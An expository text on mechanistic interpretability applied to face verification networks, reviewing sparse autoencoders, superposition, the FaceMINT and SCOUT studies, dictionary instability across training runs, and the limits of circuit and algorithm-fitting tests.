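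A description of a network can also be short enough to read without explaining the network's decisions. Suzuki and Wang estimate that a person reading day and night could read about 4 billion bits a year. At that rate, reading all the weights of a face network with 50 million weights of 16 bits each would take about ten weeks, and the reader still could not say why the gate refused the traveller.

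The reader lacks a coarser description of the network. Sarkar points out that engineers calculate how water flows with equations that leave out its molecules, and that knowing every molecule would not help them much. A manageable number of features may similarly describe a face network in place of its weights, but we cannot tell whether such a description exists from the network's complexity alone.

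## Looking for features inside the network, from 2023

To find out whether a face network has a coarser description than its weights, researchers have to look for one in the values it computes between the photograph and the score. This work is called mechanistic interpretability. It aims at the most demanding kind of explanation, a true account of the steps from input to output that is short enough to read. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, divides the work into finding features, the pieces of information a network holds at some layer, and circuits, the connected parts that combine those pieces into behaviour. Research on face networks has so far mostly looked for features, which don't by themselves show how the network combines them.

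### More features than neurons

Most single units, the obvious place to look first, respond to several unrelated things. A popular explanation is the superposition hypothesis. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) summarises it as the claim that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of the neurons' values.

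Two units can store three features this way. Suppose "hat" has the direction (1, 0), "beard" (−0.5, 0.87) and "glasses" (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. A face with only a hat gives the units the values (1, 0). We read a feature by multiplying each unit's value by the matching number in the feature's direction and adding the products, counting a negative total as zero. This correctly gives 1 for the hat and 0 for the others. A hat with a beard gives the units (0.5, 0.87), and both features are detected, but at half strength. With all three features, the directions cancel and the units hold (0, 0), the same as for a bare face. Storage like this only works if few features are present at once.

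If networks do this, the features ought to be recoverable by a search for directions that rebuild the network's values a few at a time. A sparse autoencoder, which researchers began using on language models in 2023, carries out this search. Its encoder turns the values x into a much longer list z of numbers, mostly zeros. Its decoder multiplies each number by a direction from a learned dictionary and adds up the results to get a reconstruction x̂. Training minimises the average of

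‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_m|)

where the first part measures the reconstruction error and the second makes it costly to use many entries. Take the face with a hat and a beard, the three directions above and λ = 0.1:

| Code for hat, beard, glasses | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

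The second and third codes both rebuild the values perfectly, but the penalty is lower for the one that leaves out the glasses. The last code scores better than both because slightly understating every feature lowers the penalty. A common variant called TopK avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest numbers.

The loss has no term for meaning. If the dictionary had an entry with the direction (0.5, 0.87), a code using that entry alone would have a loss of only about 0.10. So if hats and beards usually occur together in the training photographs, training may well produce one entry for "hat with beard" and none for either alone.

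### Straight lines again, in hidden variables

LIME approximated the network's output near one photograph by a weighted sum of patches. A sparse autoencoder approximates the network's internal values by a weighted sum of directions, and it uses the same directions for every photograph. This linearity assumption is different from LIME's and more plausible, because the features can still be very complicated functions of the pixels.

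A verifier would benefit a great deal if the bet paid off. Suppose the embeddings a and b are sums of dictionary entries. Multiplying out their product gives

a · b = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢ(a) zⱼ(b) (dᵢ · dⱼ)

plus whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. With 32 active entries per face this is a table of 1,024 terms, one of which might be "beard in A with beard in B". The table would resemble that of the patch-based verifier RRFNet, but with properties in place of regions. Rotating all the embeddings and the dictionary together would leave every term unchanged.

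Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer the best recent evidence that the directions are real. They proved that if a model's representations are sparse weighted sums of features that occur in sufficiently varied combinations, larger dictionaries should keep the most common features of smaller ones. They then trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 entries on two models that turn text into embeddings. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-entry dictionaries had a match in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, whereas the sets of directions found by principal component analysis, an older method, usually shared none and never more than 15%. These results fit the hypothesis but do not rule out other reasons for the overlap.

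There is also evidence against the idea that networks store concepts linearly. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) list several studies that found concepts in networks which no linear rule captures, and they see no prior reason to expect a non-linear system to store information linearly. Head angle may be stored non-linearly in face embeddings, since the average embeddings for five angles formed a horseshoe when Plesh and colleagues plotted them.

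Peng and colleagues reply that curved shapes can arise from straight directions whose strengths vary together. Suppose a face network has separate directions for "facing left", "facing forward" and "facing right". As a head turns, the first fades while the second grows, then the second fades while the third grows, and the embedding follows a curved path. This may save the hypothesis, but it makes the dictionary less useful as an explanation, because the angle of the head is spread across three entries and has none of its own. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, similarly describe the method as covering a curved surface with flat patches.

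### A dictionary for face embeddings

In *FaceMINT*, Rot, Jutreša and colleagues (2025) applied these tools to face recognition, following a 2024 workshop paper, *Investigating the Interpretability of Biometric Face Templates Using Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on embeddings from two networks, AdaFace and SwinFace, using Glint360K, a collection of about 17 million face photographs. Each autoencoder had a dictionary of 65,536 entries for embeddings of 512 numbers.

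The reconstructions were nearly perfect, but this is less impressive because the best settings used between 200 and 941 active entries per face. Each embedding has only 512 numbers, and any 512 independent directions can rebuild it exactly. A code with 941 active entries is longer than the embedding it describes. Several of the most readable AdaFace entries came from the dictionary that used 941.

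To name the entries, the researchers sampled 200 per dictionary from those that responded to between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000 photographs, leaving out entries that responded to only one person. Two examiners looked at up to 256 of the photographs that activated each entry most strongly, and they counted the entry as interpretable if they agreed on what it meant. Relatively few entries qualified. Most of the entries that responded to over a tenth of all photographs showed no pattern. The paper presents 16 named features, including infants, baseball caps, eyeglasses, squinting, bindis and "older men, beards", but not the distance between the eyes.

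Eighty-nine people then described in their own words what the photographs for 11 of these entries had in common. The infants were recognised by 98% and the caricatures by 99%, but only 25% saw squinting, 19% red cheeks and 17% a large forehead. The respondents came from the researchers' own groups and social circles, so a broader sample might have agreed less. The results are a little discouraging for anyone hoping to explain a match, because people most easily recognised drawing style, age and hair, and struggled with finer properties of the face, such as forehead size.

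Some entries may also partly represent specific people. Of the 256 photographs that most strongly activated "dark hair", 106 were of one person, and the 256 for "bindi" showed only 41 people.

In the most informative experiment, the researchers edited the photographs to remove beards, caps, glasses and bindis and to give bald men hair, then measured the entries again. "Older men, beards" fell from an average of 1.67 to 0, and "bindi" from 1.73 to 0.39. The entries therefore respond to what their names suggest, which a collection of similar-looking photographs could not have shown.

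Rot and colleagues also conclude that the dictionary separates features cleanly, because the number of active entries usually fell by only about one after an edit. Their other measurements suggest that it doesn't. Embeddings in the beard experiment had a length of about 22. If the beard entry's direction has length 1, as is usual, switching the entry off would move the embedding by 1.67 and keep its similarity to the original above 0.99. But removing the beard from the photographs lowered the similarity to 0.73 on average. Most of the change must therefore have come from other entries, which grew, shrank or replaced one another without changing the count.

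The average similarities ranged from 0.58 for bindis to 0.88 for glasses, still well above the thresholds of 0.25 for AdaFace and 0.2 for SwinFace, so the networks generally matched the edited face to the original. These results are weak evidence about whether beards matter in a difficult case, because each pair was a photograph and its own edited copy, which is about as easy as a genuine pair can be.

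### Making an embedding bald

A dictionary of 65,536 entries is too large to inspect by eye. *SCOUT* (Todorov, Rot and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the user type a concept and has a program look for the matching entry. The study used four face networks and a smaller dictionary of 8,192 entries, with an average of 32 active per face. The procedure for "bald" is as follows.

1. CLIP, a model that rates how well a picture fits a phrase, scores the photographs against phrases such as "hairless head" and "thick hair". The program keeps the 1,024 best and the 1,024 worst examples of baldness.
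2. For each entry, it subtracts the share of the worst examples that activate the entry from the share of the best examples that do, and keeps the ten entries with the largest difference.
3. It takes the 10,000 photographs, all of different people, that activate each of these entries most strongly. An entry survives if CLIP judges at least 80% of them to show a bald person.
4. It adds the surviving entry's direction d, scaled to length 1, to other embeddings, and a decoder network turns the results into pictures.

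The edited embedding is

x′ = (x + αd) / ‖x + αd‖

where α sets the strength of the edit. At α = 0.4, CLIP's score for baldness in the decoded pictures rose by 0.28 to 0.53, depending on the face network. CLIP judged these pictures with different phrases from those that had selected the entry, which makes the result more convincing. For four further concepts, a second, independently trained decoder showed changes in the same direction, so one decoder's habits probably don't explain them.

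The third step matters because a search through thousands of entries will turn up some that fit by luck. If each of 8,192 irrelevant entries had a 1% chance of passing a test, about 82 would pass. Enkhbayar handled this problem more formally in a small language model by comparing entries with artificial copies, which could not carry information about the answer. Of the 512 most active entries, 129 did enough better than their copies at predicting whether a film review was positive, with an expected share of false discoveries of at most 10%. This result links the entries to the label, but not to anything the network does.

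Reconstructions from SCOUT's dictionary had an average cosine similarity of only 0.77 to 0.83 with the original embeddings, so between 31% and 41% of an embedding's squared length is missing. The reported mean squared errors of 0.0006 to 0.0008 are consistent with these similarities only if they are averages per coordinate. They are large on that scale, because the average squared coordinate of an embedding of length 1 is only 0.002. Todorov and colleagues accept the loss because they want a compact set of concepts for editing, but it is a serious problem for explaining a match. The missing parts of two AdaFace embeddings could contribute up to 0.40 to their similarity, which is above the threshold of 0.25 that Rot and colleagues give for AdaFace, so a pair could match entirely because of something that is not in the dictionary.

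### An edit that hardly ever changes the answer

Todorov and colleagues then tested whether editing disturbs recognition. They took pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild and moved only one embedding in each pair along a dictionary direction, with α = 1. They repeated this for every direction in the dictionary, using a match threshold at which one in 100 pairs of different people matched before the edits.

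| Face network | False non-matches, unedited (%) | Average over directions (%) | Worst direction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaFace, 50 layers | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| AdaFace, transformer | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| CosFace, Swin transformer | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| ArcFace, 100 layers | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.63 |

Even the worst direction added only 0.50 percentage points. So an engineer can read baldness from an embedding, increase it until the decoded face has no hair, and still get the same match in nearly every case. This supports readability and counts against effect, two of the four claims behind "because", at least for these pairs. A good verifier should behave this way, since people can lose their hair between passport photos.

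The geometry makes the result less surprising, though. If d is at right angles to the first embedding a, then pushing with α = 1 changes the similarity with the second embedding b from s to

s′ = (s + d · b) / √2

When b has little of the feature, d · b is near zero and the similarity falls to 0.71 of its old value. A genuine pair at 0.60 falls to 0.42. With a threshold of 0.25, only pairs that started below 0.35 would fail, and few pairs in this collection start that low because they are easy to match. A random direction in 512 dimensions would usually have almost the same effect, because it would be nearly at right angles to both embeddings in the pair. Comparing the results with those for random directions would therefore show whether the test measures anything specific to baldness.

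A border gate would also need a stricter threshold than one that accepts one stranger in 100, so more genuine pairs would lie close to the threshold. The test changed one direction at a time, but real photographs differ in many features at once. A traveller may have lost hair, grown a beard and put on glasses since the passport photograph.

The larger gap is that Todorov and colleagues do not report false matches after editing, though the formula suggests that these could matter more. Suppose two strangers have a similarity of 0.10, and the second is bald with d · b = 0.3. Pushing the first embedding towards "bald" raises the similarity to 0.40/1.41, or 0.28, and the verifier accepts the pair. Adding a feature to an embedding brings it closer to everyone who has that feature, so a direction can seem harmless when tested on genuine pairs and still make strangers more likely to match.

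SCOUT also compares well with two programs that edit the picture and then compute a new embedding. At the strongest edits for baldness, SCOUT's embeddings had a similarity of 0.91 to the originals, compared with 0.49 and 0.55 for the other two programs. But SCOUT never sends its decoded pictures back through the face network, so the 0.91 only measures a change made within the embedding space. A photograph of the same man without hair might have a different embedding from the one SCOUT produced, as the beard experiment in FaceMINT suggests.

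### The same network, a different dictionary

An entry called "bald" would be a better explanation if everyone who trained a dictionary on the same network found it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of about 131,000 entries on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. The dictionaries shared only 30% of their features. The attribution impossibility theorem showed that retraining a network can change which feature matters most, but here the network stayed the same. Two people examining the face verifier at the gate with this method could therefore find different features.

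Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, an older language model, and counted how often individual features reappeared. Two features matched if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. That allows an angle of about 45 degrees between them, but random directions in so many dimensions are hardly ever that close. On average, a feature reappeared in about three quarters of the other runs, though most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or hardly any.

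Removing stable features, those that reappeared across runs, from the reconstruction damaged the language model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features also tended to respond to fragments of words or to punctuation. Although the unstable features differed from run to run, together they filled much the same region of the space each time. Two runs can therefore describe the same region with different sets of features without either being wrong, but a reference to one of those features is meaningful only if the run is specified.

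Gerasimov and colleagues also mention that sparse autoencoders trained on language models with random weights can still produce features with plausible descriptions, a finding similar to those from the scrambling tests for heat maps. A plausible description therefore doesn't prove that the network learned anything.

Even when everyone agrees on a dictionary, a single face can have more than one explanation. For example, a dictionary might have four entries with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The embedding (1.4, 1.4) equals 1.4 times the first plus 1.4 times the second, but it also equals the third plus the fourth. Both codes use two entries and have none in common. Nelson and colleagues proved that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct equally well and still switch on different entries.

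They made three changes to try to repair it. They allowed entries to have negative strengths, so that "bald" and "full hair" could share one entry. They also penalised dictionaries in which entries that might be active together point in similar directions, and gave the encoder several steps to find a code. They proved that two runs must nearly agree if the reconstruction error is small, the active entries are distinct enough and the combinations are varied enough. The table shows how much the active entries of two runs overlapped, where 1 means complete agreement.

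| Version | Artificial data | Pythia-160M, a language model | DINOv2, an image model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Negative strengths allowed | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Also with distinct directions | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Also with a multistep encoder | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

The full repair works almost perfectly on artificial data, where a true dictionary exists. It does worse than the standard version on real networks, although it reconstructs best. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the training procedure failing to find the right solution. They may be right, but the results would be much the same if real networks had no single true dictionary.

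Another remedy from Gerasimov and colleagues is to pool the features from many runs, remove near-duplicates and start a new dictionary from the features that reappear most often. After brief further training, this dictionary reconstructed almost as well as the usual kind. The method resembles averaging attributions over retrained models, but it avoids the main drawback of that approach because all the runs describe the one network in use.

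Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. They proved that under their assumptions a model has only one efficient dictionary, apart from the order of its entries. Any smaller dictionary that also describes the model exactly has to use at least twice as many entries for some input. In their view, dictionaries disagree mainly because they are too small and merge features that occur together. In their dictionary of 4,096 entries, a single entry responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. Their dictionary of 131,072 had separate entries for these. The "hat with beard" entry would be a similar merger, and training would split it if the dictionary had room for both parts and enough photographs showed one without the other.

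### Circuits and algorithms that fit too easily

Even with a perfect dictionary of features, researchers would still have to find out how the network combines them. A circuit is a set of a network's parts that reproduces some behaviour when the rest is switched off or replaced. A network with only 100 parts has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets, about 10³⁰, which is too many to try. Researchers usually search for circuits with heuristics, which may find one that works without showing how many others would.

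*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that different circuits can reproduce a model's behaviour exactly, and that a single circuit can have more than one valid interpretation. Suppose part of a verifier checks whether both people wear glasses or neither does. It might count the pairs of glasses and answer "no" if the count is one. Or it might check for "both" and for "neither" separately and answer "yes" if either holds. Both methods give the same answer for every pair of photographs, so only the network's intermediate values can show which one it uses.

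The usual test is to intervene inside the network. Sutter and colleagues applied it to language models that complete a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The proposed algorithm first works out the order of the names, then picks the recipient. They ran the model on two sentences, took the part of its internal values that supposedly represents the order in one, inserted it into the run on the other, and checked whether the model then named the person the algorithm would name. To find which part to move, they trained a map that translates the model's internal values into the algorithm's variables and back.

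If the map may be any invertible function, the test becomes worthless. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, every algorithm that solves a task then fits every network that solves it. The main conditions are that each layer keeps all the information about the input and can produce every possible answer. The map can then recover the whole input from the layer, carry out the algorithm itself, and choose internal values that lead to the right output, so the researcher credits the network with work done by the map.

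In practice, the algorithm could be fitted even to language models that cannot do the task. With flexible maps, it fitted models with random weights perfectly, and it could also be fitted to small trained models. These maps also worked on sentences not used to train them, which the proof does not guarantee because it shows only that a map exists. A map limited to rotations and reflections came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model.

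The test is therefore informative only because it is limited to linear maps, and that limit is justified only if networks store their variables linearly. A researcher who allows only linear maps may miss a variable stored along a curve, such as head angle. But if any map is allowed, the researcher will find whatever algorithm they propose. In a face verifier, they could "find" a procedure that compares ears first and eyes second, as long as it gave the same answers as the verifier. By Günther and colleagues' standard, this explanation would be uninformative because it would fit any other verifier with the same answers equally well.

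### Full understanding or a useful tool

These difficulties have divided researchers over what to aim for. In 2025 Google DeepMind's safety researchers published negative results for sparse autoencoders on downstream tasks, which use the features for some further purpose. They announced in the post's title, cited in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), that they were giving the research lower priority. Paulo and Belrose keep the method but regard its features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition", not as the list of what the network truly uses.

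Peng and colleagues prefer to build larger dictionaries. They apply their diagnosis to the dictionaries Anthropic trained on its model Claude 3 Sonnet, where features for Alcatraz and other places in San Francisco cluster around one for the Golden Gate Bridge. They suspect that these entries all contain a shared "San Francisco" feature, because training allowed too few active entries per text to list it separately. In their own dictionaries, the typical similarity between entries for words with related beginnings fell from 0.144 to 0.008 as the dictionary grew from about 32,000 entries to 131,000. If they are right, the early results were disappointing because researchers stopped before the dictionaries were large enough. Nelson and colleagues share the ambition, but argue that a claim to full understanding requires at least that separate runs agree, since two runs that give different mechanisms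 for one network cannot both have found the true one.

The modest aim already has some value for a face verifier. In a 2025 paper, Peng and colleagues recommended sparse autoencoders for discovering unknown concepts, not for acting on known ones. This could help with the unknown cues that heat maps failed to reveal. An engineer who never suspected that a network had learned one camera's blur might find an entry that responds to it, and would then know what to test. The search may be slow. Rot and colleagues' examiners looked at 200 entries per dictionary, and examining all 65,536 the same way would take more than 300 times as long. SCOUT takes less than five minutes per concept, but it requires someone to think of the concept first.
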